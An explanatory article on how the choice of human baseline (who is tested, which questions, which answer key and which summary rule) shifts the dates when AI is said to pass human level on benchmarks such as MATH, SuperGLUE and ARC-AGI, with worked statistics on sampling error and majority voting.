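# Human baselines and the dates when AI is said to pass human level

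## What does it mean to say that AI passed human level on a test?

Researchers compare AI models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark's designers often give some of the questions to people too, and the score used to represent people is called the human baseline. Saying that AI has reached human level on a test means that some model's score has reached that baseline. The baseline may come from a few thousand crowd workers, a handful of specialists or a single student, even though the claim sounds as if it is about people in general.

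On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, "human level" means one student's score, either 40% or 90% depending on which of two students is chosen. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school contests and set 5,000 aside for testing. A program checks whether the final answer in a model's written solution matches the stored one. The best language model they tried got 6.9% right. For a rough comparison with people, they gave six university students one hour to solve 20 problems drawn at random from the test set, calculating by hand. A computer science PhD student who does not much like mathematics solved 8, or 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, solved 18, or 90%, and missed the other two through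 arithmetic slips. The remaining four students solved 13, 14, 15 and 18.

The date when AI reached human level on MATH differs by almost two years depending on whether the human is the PhD student or the medallist. AI reached the student's level in June 2022, when *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) presented Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text that scored 50.3%. It reached the medallist's level in May 2024, when Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 gave a score of 91.1% for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics.

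The gap depends partly on how the models were tested. Minerva's 50.3% comes from sampling 64 solutions to each problem and keeping the most common answer. With one solution per problem it scored 33.6%, below the PhD student's 40%. The Gemini figure comes from sampling 256 solutions and selecting one. If each model gets only one answer per problem, models pass both human scores later. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, passes the PhD student with 42.5%, according to *MuggleMath* (2023). OpenAI's o1, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, passes the medallist's 90% in September 2024, with 94.8% according to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The gap is then about a year and a half. Tools also affect the scores. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a reader pointed out that GPT-4 with a code interpreter had already reached 84.3%,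 on problems of a kind that the students had worked by hand. Time limits, tools and repeated attempts affect every comparison between people and models, but the question here is what the human number stands for.

The frontier score is the best score any model has reached by a given date. A crossing date is the date of the first model whose score reaches a stated human baseline, and it is meaningless without that baseline. The human range is the interval between a low and a high human baseline on the same test. On MATH, it runs from 40% to 90%.

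In mid-2023 the frontier score was somewhere among those of the other students. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported in May that an OpenAI model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems, which would put it ahead of the student who got 15 out of 20. Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper who had commissioned forecasts of future scores, counted only 69.6% for the end of June, because the method behind the higher figure used training data that the forecasting rules excluded. That score was above that of the student who got 13 and less than half a percentage point below that of the student who got 14.

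Human level could also be set above the whole range. Hendrycks and colleagues write that an expert with enough time could in theory get 100%. By that standard, o1 did not reach human level.

### The four choices inside a baseline

Anyone who sets a human baseline decides, knowingly or not, who takes the test, which questions they answer, which answers count as correct, and how to combine the scores into one number.

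A baseline's reference group is the people whose scores it summarises. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) traced the human scores behind SuperGLUE, a suite of ten English language-understanding tasks. The best models had outscored people on six of them, including a reading task called ReCoRD, whose reference group was 2,257 crowd workers who earned an average of $3.60 an hour. The best model scored 96.4 on ReCoRD, compared with 91.7 for the workers. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the pay contributed to this result, which is plausible, but nobody reran the task at a higher wage to measure the effect.

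A summary statistic is the rule that turns many people's scores into one number, such as a mean, a median, the best score or a majority vote. SuperGLUE uses different rules for different tasks. On a task about whether a word keeps its meaning from one sentence to another, the human baseline of 80% is an average over four sets of answers. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, five people answered each question, the most common answer counted, and the baseline is 93.6%. The difference may come partly from the tasks and partly from the rule. Suppose five people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority answer is then right about 94% of the time, so voting raises the same people's baseline by 14 points. Real annotators tend to get the same questions wrong, so the actual increase is smaller. The rule also matters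 on MATH. The six students' mean score is about 72%, and by that baseline AI reached human level in May 2023, provided the 78% from Lightman and colleagues counts.

People rarely answer the whole test. The models on the SuperGLUE leaderboard answered every test question, but for most tasks the human score is based on 100 questions, which for one task is 3% of the test set. The students tested on MATH saw 20 of the 5,000 test problems, so luck plays a large part in their scores. For someone who solves 18 of the 20, a standard 95% confidence interval for the score on the full test runs from about 70% to 97%, and for someone who solves 8, it runs from about 22% to 61%. The models' scores have the same problem to a lesser degree. *HARP* (2024) notes that o1's result is for MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems.

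People also reuse baselines for sets of questions other than the ones the humans answered. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which places human groups and AI models on a common scale, lists the 40% and the 90% as human scores on "MATH level 5", the hardest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels. The students' problems came from the whole test set, so the PhD student, at least, would probably have scored lower on level 5 alone.

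Scores also depend on the answer key, the answers that the benchmark counts as correct. A person who disagrees with the key loses the point, even if the key is wrong. Declerck and colleagues give an example from SuperGLUE in which a passage explains that shower gel works perfectly well as a shampoo. The question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the keyed answer is "true". A careful reader would answer "false" and be marked wrong. A model trained on thousands of examples from the same source may still give the keyed answer, because it can learn accidental patterns that a person would never notice. Such errors lower the human score but may not lower the model's. The theoretical 100% for experts on MATH also assumes a key without mistakes.

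Readers can account for these choices only if papers report them, and Declerck and colleagues found that papers often omit the number of annotators and their backgrounds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the resources they had during the test. It also calls for a short justification when the human summary statistic is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's.

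### "Average human" and "top expert"

On each benchmark, "average human" and "top expert" describe whoever took that particular test, not fixed levels of ability that a model passes one after the other. In the table of published baselines that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compiled, the "average human" score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is 34.5% and comes from crowd workers. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, it is 88.4% and comes from crowd workers who had at least a high-school degree and had first answered some qualifying examples correctly. On SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, it comes from nine people without special training.

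The same table classes MATH's PhD student as a "skilled generalist", which seems fair, since a computer science PhD student has studied far more mathematics than most adults, even one who doesn't enjoy it. The 40% is therefore not an estimate of what an average person would score, though it is easy to mistake for one because it is the lowest human figure for MATH. The same tier includes annotators with at least a bachelor's degree, who scored 96.8% on GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. Neither number is wrong, but passing one is not comparable to passing the other.

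Among experts, credentials are a poor guide to who will score highest. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark whose problems range from olympiad questions to research mathematics, reports scores for five teams of five people because its designers thought one type of expert would not be enough. On the 79 problems that people attempted, a team of mathematics majors with International Mathematical Olympiad experience outscored every other team, including one of researchers with doctorates in mathematics and computer science. If the designers had tested only the researchers, the "expert" baseline would have been lower and easier for models to pass.

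Charts of AI progress usually reduce all this to one line. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, plots eleven benchmarks, MATH among them, against a single "human baseline" at 100%, and expresses each year's best model as a percentage of it. What that does to MATH depends on the student:

| Human baseline on MATH | Minerva, 2022 (50.3%) | o1, 2024 (94.8%) |
|---|---|---|
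| PhD student, 40% | 126% of baseline | 237% of baseline |
| IMO gold medallist, 90% | 56% of baseline | 105% of baseline |

Minerva is about halfway to human level if the baseline is the medallist, and comfortably past it if the baseline is the PhD student. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* uses a different scale, with human performance at zero and each benchmark's first AI result at minus 100, but it has the same problem. The human line on such a chart represents a different group of people for each curve, and often a different summary statistic too, although readers who see several curves cross it will naturally take it for a single level of ability.

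### What people use the dates for

People often use crossing dates to judge how fast AI moves through the range of human ability, from the level of a weak performer to that of the best. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, explains why this speed matters. The width of the range affects how much time passes between AI capable enough to affect the economy and AI capable enough to threaten human survival. A long gap gives researchers the chance to improve their safety methods by trial and error on systems that are not yet dangerous, which a short gap may not.

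The time AI takes to cross the range of human performance has varied widely between tasks. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that AI took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman chess, from 1957 to 2006. For labelling photographs, its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives three years, from 2012 to 2015. This difference is large enough that it would remain even under quite different definitions of where the human range begins and ends.

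The three-year figure on its own is more sensitive to who was tested. Its "beginner" level is the median of five people, members of the group and a few friends, whose accuracy ranged from 74% to 89% with no time limit. Its upper level is the 5.1% error rate of the better of two annotators who had practised on the image categories. The model that passed this annotator in 2015 had an error rate of about 4.5%, little more than half a percentage point lower. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how a talented and thoroughly trained person would score, since people don't compete at labelling ImageNet pictures. With a slightly better annotator, the second date would have been later and the figure would have been more than three years.

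## How far does the date move when the baseline moves?

How long a better ImageNet annotator would have delayed the crossing depends on how fast models were improving at that point. Write S(t) for the frontier score at time t and B for the human baseline. The crossing date T is then the time at which S(T) = B. If the baseline goes up a little, the frontier score has to climb that much further, so

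change in date ≈ change in baseline ÷ slope of S at the crossing.

Raising the human baseline by five points delays the date when AI passes it by three months if the frontier score rises 20 points a year, and by a year if the score rises five points a year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, scores listed by the research institute Epoch AI rose from 35% for Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023 to 87% for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. That is an average of 26 points a year, so each point added to the baseline would delay the date by about two weeks.

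### The S-curve version

An average hides the fact that the slope changes. Scores on a benchmark tend to start low, rise quickly and then flatten, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note. The usual formula for such a shape is the logistic curve:

S(t) = c / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here c is the score ceiling, the highest score a perfect solver could expect, which is below 100% if the answer key contains errors. The midpoint t₀ is the time when the frontier score is half of c, and the growth rate k sets how quickly the curve gets from bottom to top. To find the crossing date, set S(T) equal to B. Rearranging gives e^(−k(T − t₀)) = (c − B)/B, and taking logarithms gives

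T(B) = t₀ + (1/k) ln(B / (c − B)).

The derivative of T with respect to B is the sensitivity, the extra time per unit of baseline:

dT/dB = c / (kB(c − B)).

This example uses invented values, k = 1.5 per year and c = 0.95. The table shows when the curve reaches three baselines and how many days raising each baseline by one point would add, with a ceiling of 100% for comparison.

| Baseline | Years after midpoint, c = 0.95 | Days per extra point | Years after midpoint, c = 1 | Days per extra point |
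|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.69 | 13 | 0.56 | 12 |
| 81% | 1.17 | 20 | 0.97 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.93 | 51 | 1.46 | 27 |

With the lower ceiling, raising the baseline from 70% to 81% delays the date by about six months, and raising it nine more points delays the date by about another nine months. Near the top, the delay depends on how much of the remaining distance to the ceiling each move removes. The first move cuts that distance by less than half, from 25 points to 14, and the second cuts it by almost two-thirds, from 14 to 5. The sensitivity formula holds only for small changes because the slope falls as the baseline rises. At 20 days per point, it would give a delay of only six months for the nine points above 81%.

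A post on the blog Freedom to Tinker uses a simpler model in which AI's error rate falls exponentially and crosses a constant human error rate. In that model, halving the human error rate delays the crossing by the same amount of time whether the rate goes from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Near the top of the logistic curve, halving the distance between the human baseline and c likewise delays the crossing by almost the same amount each time.

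Raising the ceiling from 95% to 100% shortens the two intervals to about five and six months. It barely changes the delay added by each percentage point of baseline at 70%, but nearly halves that delay at 90%. The curve reaches a 95% baseline about two years after the midpoint if the ceiling is 100%, but never reaches it if the ceiling is 95%.

Some measures have no ceiling, and on these the same proportional error in the baseline moves the date equally far whether the baseline is high or low. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from models' scores, finds that this horizon doubles about every six months. At that rate, if all the human times were wrong by a factor of ten, the crossing dates would move by 3.3 doublings, or about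 20 months, for short and long tasks alike. A re-analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, puts the effect of a tenfold error at no more than about a year, which implies faster doubling than BRIDGE finds.

### How far to trust the curve

The growth rate k depends on the benchmark as well as on the models. Ho and colleagues put model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, and treat each score as a logistic function of the difference between them. Each benchmark has its own steepness, which is high if its questions are of similar difficulty and low if they range from easy to hard. They find that frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year, so k is about 0.55 times the steepness. A benchmark with k = 1.5 would need a steepness of about 2.7, compared with 1 for WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles that is their reference point. They also find that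 the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. After that, a disagreement of a few points about the human score would move the date about half as far as before.

The long delays near the ceiling are uncertain, because in the same paper a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well as the S-curve did. On a straight line, every point takes the same time. If the line were as steep as the example curve is at its midpoint, going from 81% to 90% would take three months rather than the curve's nine. The comparison covered whole benchmarks, so it doesn't show which shape fits better in the last few points, where the two differ most. Guessing matters less, because starting the example curve from 25%, as a four-option test requires, lengthens each of the two intervals by only a couple of weeks.

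Crossings that have already happened can be dated from the models' recorded scores, without the curve. Forecasts do need the curve, and *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows why they are unreliable. Early data show the growth rate but very little about the midpoint or the ceiling. The paper plots four S-curves that coincide at first and then level off at heights that differ by a factor of ten. A forecaster usually has to assume a ceiling. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) assumed 100% for all but one of their benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. If the true ceiling is lower, their method will tend to give dates that are too early for high scores. When they predicted frontier scores directly from release dates, the predictions typically missed later models' scores by 12.5 points, which is nearly six months of progress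 at the average pace on GPQA Diamond.

### Sampling error

The human baseline is itself an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. The standard error of a score B on n questions is then √(B(1 − B)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a score of 70% on 198 questions, the margin is about 6 points, which moves the crossing date on the example curve by nearly three months in either direction.

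Miller's margin is slightly too small for short tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) found in simulations that intervals of this kind on 100 questions contained the true score 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is lopsided for scores close to 0% or 100%. For a score of 90% on 198 questions, it runs from 85% to 93.4%. That is narrower than the interval around 70%, but the curve is so flat near 90% that the crossing date could be six months earlier or ten months later.

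With fewer questions, it may be unclear whether a model has passed human level at all. *HUME* (2025) compared people with models on tasks such as classifying and grouping texts, using 20 to 50 items per task. On one emotion-classification task, people scored 45.8%, with an interval from 32.6% to 59.7%. The best model scored 75.4%, well above that interval, but in 12 of the 26 comparisons the model's score fell inside the human interval.

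Testing only a few people adds a separate error that more questions do not reduce. If people's abilities differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five people has a standard error of 4.5 points, even if each answers thousands of questions. This is more than the 3.3 points that come from having only 198 questions.

In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) separated these errors on a benchmark adapted from a detective board game. Five people and 22 models answered 37 questions about 11 cases, with each answer marked from 0 to 3. The people's overall scores ranged from 0.89 to 1.80, with a mean of 1.43. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 1.45, which puts it at an estimated 53rd percentile, above 53% of people like these. Leelawat and Griffin then recalculated that percentile many times on random resamples of their data. Resampling only the questions gave a 95% interval from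 the 34th percentile to the 71st, while resampling only the people gave one from the 1st to the 82nd. For GPT-5, which comfortably outscored all five players, the two intervals were about equally narrow. Having so few people therefore added the most uncertainty for a model close to the human average, which is where a model is when it crosses an average-human baseline.

A standard 95% interval for the mean of those five scores runs from about 1.0 to 1.9. Of the models tested, GPT-4o was the first to pass the lower figure, in May 2024, and o3 the first to pass the upper one, in April 2025. The small sample alone therefore makes the date when AI matched the average player uncertain by 11 months.

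Medical researchers have long had to deal with this problem, because their studies often give the same scans to several doctors. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* repeats a recommendation to use at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are meant to apply to other readers and cases. A study can also collect many answers from only a few people. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, which compared 11 radiologists with commercial AI software, objects that the study treated more than 16,000 findings as independent when they came from those 11 people and 50 cases. It concludes that the study probably overstated the statistical significance of its results.

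### Giving people and models the same questions

Models' scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which averages out the randomness in their answers, but the standard errors are still 2 to 3 points because the benchmark has few questions. If a model and a group of people each score about 70% on different sets of 198 questions, the 95% margin for the difference between their scores is about 9 points, or nearly four months on the example curve.

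Much of this noise disappears if both answer the same questions. An easy set then raises both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes the effect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the alternative to judging two students by exams from different years, where the higher mark may just mean an easier exam. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

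√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, question by question. With r = 0.5, the 9-point margin falls to about 6 points.

That correlation is realistic for two language models, but a person and a model may find different questions hard, in which case the gain is smaller. Leelawat and Griffin found, for example, that models did worse on longer cases, relative to people. For HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that comparing two models on the same problems cuts the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and that averaging many answers from each model cuts it to between 2 and 4. Averaging doesn't work for an individual person, who, as Wang points out, can't forget the previous attempt, so the human equivalent is to test more people. Shared questions also don't help much if the instructions differ,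 so *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI with human abilities, calls for the same instructions, answer format and tools for both.

### Steps at model releases

A smooth curve only approximates the frontier score, which rises when developers release a better model and stays flat in between. Two baselines can be far apart and still have the same date if the same release is the first to reach both. If a release scores between two baselines, their dates differ by at least the time until the next better model, even when the baselines are close.

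The detective game shows both effects:

| Human baseline | Score | First tested model to reach it | Release date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest player | 0.89 | GPT-4o (1.10) | May 2024 |
| Mean of the five | 1.43 | o1 (1.66) | September 2024 |
| Second-best player | 1.61 | o1 (1.66) | September 2024 |
| Best player | 1.80 | o3 (2.04) | April 2025 |

Raising the baseline by 0.18, from the mean to the second-best player's score, doesn't change the date, but raising it another 0.19, to the best player's score, delays the date by seven months. But o1 beat the second-best player by only 0.05, less than the 0.17 uncertainty that Leelawat and Griffin give for a model's score from a single run. Had o1 scored slightly lower, the second-best player's date would also have moved to April 2025. METR (2026) similarly sees little point in caring whether a new model's time horizon is just below the previous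 best or 10% above it.

BRIDGE reduces the influence of individual releases by fitting a trend to the best model from each two-month window. This makes the trend steadier but loses any precision finer than two months.

A release may also have more than one date. Pimpale and colleagues use the day a model officially became available to the public. Others use the day its developer announced the scores, which can be much earlier. OpenAI published results for o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Leelawat and Griffin date o1 to September 2024, when OpenAI announced it and released a preview version, but the full model came out in December. If we count from December, the best player stayed ahead of AI for about four months longer than the second-best, instead of seven.

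### When the baseline matters

Suppose two research groups disagree by five points about the human score on a benchmark with a ceiling of 95%. If k is 3 and their baselines are 45% and 50%, their crossing dates differ by less than a month on the smooth curve, and a single release may well pass both. In that case, more careful human testing would hardly be worthwhile for the date alone. If k is 0.75 and their baselines are 85% and 90%, the dates are a year apart. At that pace, even a group that measured 90% by testing people on 198 questions could not date the crossing precisely, because the Wilson interval would allow a date from a year earlier to 19 months later.

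## Who stands for the average human?

These margins of error are valid only if the people tested are a random sample of the group they represent. "Average human" baselines rarely meet that condition, because researchers usually test a convenience sample of whoever was easy to recruit. Adding more people of the same kind doesn't bring the sample's average closer to the population's.

SimpleBench's human baseline of 83.7% is the average score of nine people. If their scores varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for that average would run from about 76% to 91%. By May 2026 models scored close to the human average, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). With only nine people tested, it is hard to tell whether those models are just below the average person or already above.

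OSWorld tests whether a model can operate an ordinary desktop computer. Its human score, about 72%, comes from computer science students who did not know the software in the tasks. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab classes them as skilled generalists, not average humans. That seems right, but it isn't obvious whether using them raises or lowers the human score. The students are more at ease with computers than most adults, but an office worker who uses the same spreadsheet program every day might beat them. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for its new model. That score is for OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the test, and the students took the original, so it doesn't show that the model has passed the human baseline.

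The human score of 95.6% in *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) measures the accuracy of groups, not individuals. The dataset has 70,000 short passages, each with four possible endings, and the task is to pick the real one. Five crowd workers answered each of 400 questions, and the answer with the most votes counted. The best model tested scored 47.3%.

### Why a vote of five is not an average person

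The earlier example of five independent voters, each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, gave a majority score of about 94%. That is the chance that three, four or all five of them are right:

P(majority right) = 10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942.

The group gets a question wrong only when at least three people do, so it scores higher even though nobody has become better at the task. On the example curve with k = 1.5 and a ceiling of 100%, the 14 extra points delay the crossing date by 11 months.

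Other rules raise the score further:

| Rule for combining five people | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 80% | 60% |
| Majority vote | 94% | 68% |
| At least two are right | 99% | 91% |
| At least one is right | over 99.9% | 99% |

If a question counts as correct when any member of the group gets it right, the baseline barely distinguishes strong groups from weak ones. On yes-or-no questions, five people tossing coins would score 97%. A group also couldn't use this rule to choose its answers, as it could with a majority vote, because it would need the answer key to know which member was right.

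The gain from voting depends on independent errors. Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Combining Crowd and Machines for Multi-predicate Item Screening* (2019) summarises, assumes this independence. Under the theorem, if each voter is right more often than not, the majority vote gets closer to perfect accuracy as the group grows. Suppose instead that all five people give the same wrong answer on a tenth of the questions, and are each right 89% of the time, independently, on the rest. Each person still averages 80%, but the vote scores 89% instead of the 94% it would score if all errors were independent.

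We can also work backwards from HellaSwag's 95.6% to estimate how often individual workers were right. On two-way questions, five independent voters would each need to be right 82% of the time to reach that score together. HellaSwag has four options, so about 77% would be enough if wrong votes were spread evenly over the three wrong options and ties were broken at random. If the workers tended to get the same questions wrong, the individual figure would be higher, possibly close to 95.6%. A typical worker's score could therefore lie anywhere from the high seventies to the mid-nineties, and a model may have passed that worker long before any model passed 95.6%.

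### ARC-AGI-1: from 64% to 98%

ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. The test taker sees a few coloured grids, each paired with a transformed version, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, so they are better than most benchmarks for comparing AI with ordinary people. Even so, the human score for the first version ranges from 64% to 98%.

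*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study and reports the lowest figure. It gave puzzles to 1,729 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Most workers received five puzzles, with three attempts at each. The workers solved 76.2% of the public training puzzles and 64.2% of the harder public evaluation puzzles. An earlier study found 83.8%, but it used only 40 of the training puzzles.

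General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 77% as the crowd workers' score. That is close to LeGris and colleagues' upper estimate of 77.2% for the training puzzles, but models' headline scores come from hidden evaluation puzzles. Even the workers' score of 64.2% is too high for a direct comparison, because they had three attempts and models get two. With two attempts, the workers scored 60.2%.

A system had to score above 85% to win the grand prize from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. That figure is a target, and no group of people scored it. Codesota's leaderboard page *ARC-AGI-1* labels roughly 85% the "human average", possibly because it is close to the early 83.8%.

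The 98% figure has at least two possible origins. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) mentions two people who scored 97% and 98% on the original hidden puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) attributes 98% to a "human panel" of at least two people, based on the public evaluation puzzles. LeGris and colleagues found that, for 97.8% of those public puzzles, at least one of the roughly ten workers who tried each puzzle solved it within two attempts. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 98% twice, once for a panel and once for graduates in science and engineering. A score of 98% can therefore describe one very able person or the combined results of a group whose members average 60%.

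AI passed three of these four baselines (64%, 77% and 85%) at once in December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000. The best score in that year's prize competition had been 55.5%. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored only 53% at its medium setting, so all three dates could be later if only publicly available models count. The 98% baseline took longer. LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI* gives 95% for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026.

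### ARC-AGI-2: everyone's average and nobody's 100%

For the second version of the ARC benchmark, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in a conference room, in 90-minute sessions. They succeeded in 62% of their attempts across all the candidate puzzles. A puzzle could enter the benchmark's evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved at least one part of it within two attempts. ARC Prize lists the human panel's score as 100%.

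That 100% follows from how ARC Prize chose the puzzles. According to its *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* page, it set aside those that too few people solved. This removed every puzzle that could have lowered the score. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the remaining puzzles are easy. If nine people try a puzzle that only a quarter of the population can solve, there is a 70% chance that at least two of them will solve it.

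The average human score is less clear. ARC Prize gave 60% at launch. In the technical paper, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by puzzle. In *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum user argues that 75% is too high for the 120 puzzles used to score models on the leaderboard, because it includes easier training puzzles. The user reads from a chart that, on average, about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 puzzles, out of nine or ten who tried, which gives an average score of 53% or less. This estimate is rough, but it covers only the puzzles used to score models. The user knows of nobody who has scored 100% on them.

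AI passed that estimate in December 2025. A system that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%, according to ARC Prize's results for the year, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% the same month. No system had reached 60% by the end of the year. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on 19 February 2026, above the paper's 66% and 75% as well, according to AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2*. GPT-5.5 reached 85.0% on 23 April, according to TAAFT's *ARC-AGI-2*.

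The prize took longer because entrants had to run their systems offline with limited computing power. The winning score in 2025 was 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles in the results of 4 December 2026, and that the best team scored 91.25%.

| Version | Human baseline | Score | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average crowd worker, evaluation puzzles | 64% | December 2024 |
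| ARC-AGI-1 | Crowd-worker figure in the Policy Lab's table | 77% | December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Prize threshold | 85% | December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Panel, or science and engineering graduates | 98% | After December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester, leaderboard puzzles (estimate) | 53% or less | By December 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester, ARC Prize's figure | 60% | January or February 2026 |
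| ARC-AGI-2 | Prize threshold | 85% | By April 2026; December 2026 under prize rules |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved each puzzle | 100% | Above the winning 91.25% of December 2026 |

On ARC-AGI-2, AI passed the average tester within about three months, whether that average was 53% or 75%. Someone who takes the panel's 100% as human level could conclude from the same scores that AI was still behind at the end of 2026.

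ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 people and calls the games 100% solvable by humans, again because at least two people beat each one. ARC Prize lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) ended in a win. On one game, only two of 14 players won.

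The score on this version compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people needed. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, because one lucky run could make the baseline too hard to match. This change and a change to the cap on each level's score together raised scores by only about half a point.

The date hardly depends on such details, because progress was so fast. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer moves than the median person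 on 96% of levels.

### How screening and pay select the sample

Researchers who recruit online usually screen out people who don't take the task seriously. Some use attention checks, which are questions so easy that only a person who isn't reading would get them wrong. Others use a qualifying test. Both raise the human score by removing careless answers and people who find the task hard.

Zellers and colleagues screened HellaSwag's workers strictly, setting a qualifying test and dropping those who tended to prefer machine-written endings to the real ones. They took this procedure from an earlier benchmark, *SWAG* (2018), which admitted only the best scorers and later removed anyone who ranked the real ending first or second less than 55% of the time. Such a test excludes careful readers who often disagree with the answer key as well as workers who click at random.

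Zellers and colleagues also selected the questions. At first, people got only 60% of the questions based on video captions right. After the researchers replaced wrong endings that workers found realistic and kept the passages on which workers agreed most, people got 94% right. The baseline of 95.6% therefore shows how often a vote is correct on questions chosen because workers could agree on them.

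LeGris and colleagues screened less strictly. Workers had to solve a simple practice puzzle and pass a quiz about the instructions, which they could retake as often as they liked. Of those who then received evaluation puzzles, 16.7% solved none. Some probably weren't trying and others probably couldn't solve them, but the scores alone don't show which. Excluding them all would raise the average by up to 13 points. About a quarter of the evaluation group also quit early. The average would be 55.9% if they had failed all their remaining puzzles and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

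Pay affects who turns up and how hard they try. LeGris and colleagues paid participants $10 regardless of their results, plus a possible $1 bonus. ARC Prize paid its ARC-AGI-2 testers $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. This should have encouraged effort, but the forum user who estimated the 53% points out that testers with only 90 minutes could earn most by skipping hard puzzles. Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle that a person looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a skipped puzzle usually counted as a failure. People who had to stay with each puzzle would probably have scored higher.

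### The case for and against crowd workers

Crowd workers are cheap and numerous. LeGris and colleagues paid 1,729 of them $10 each, roughly $17,000 before bonuses and fees, and got about ten people's answers to each of 800 puzzles, more than nine volunteers could have covered. They also see an advantage over testing AI researchers or academics, because the workers were not chosen for their skill at the subject. The difference is large on ARC-AGI, where the two people who first tried the hidden puzzles scored over 30 points more than the average worker did on the public evaluation puzzles.

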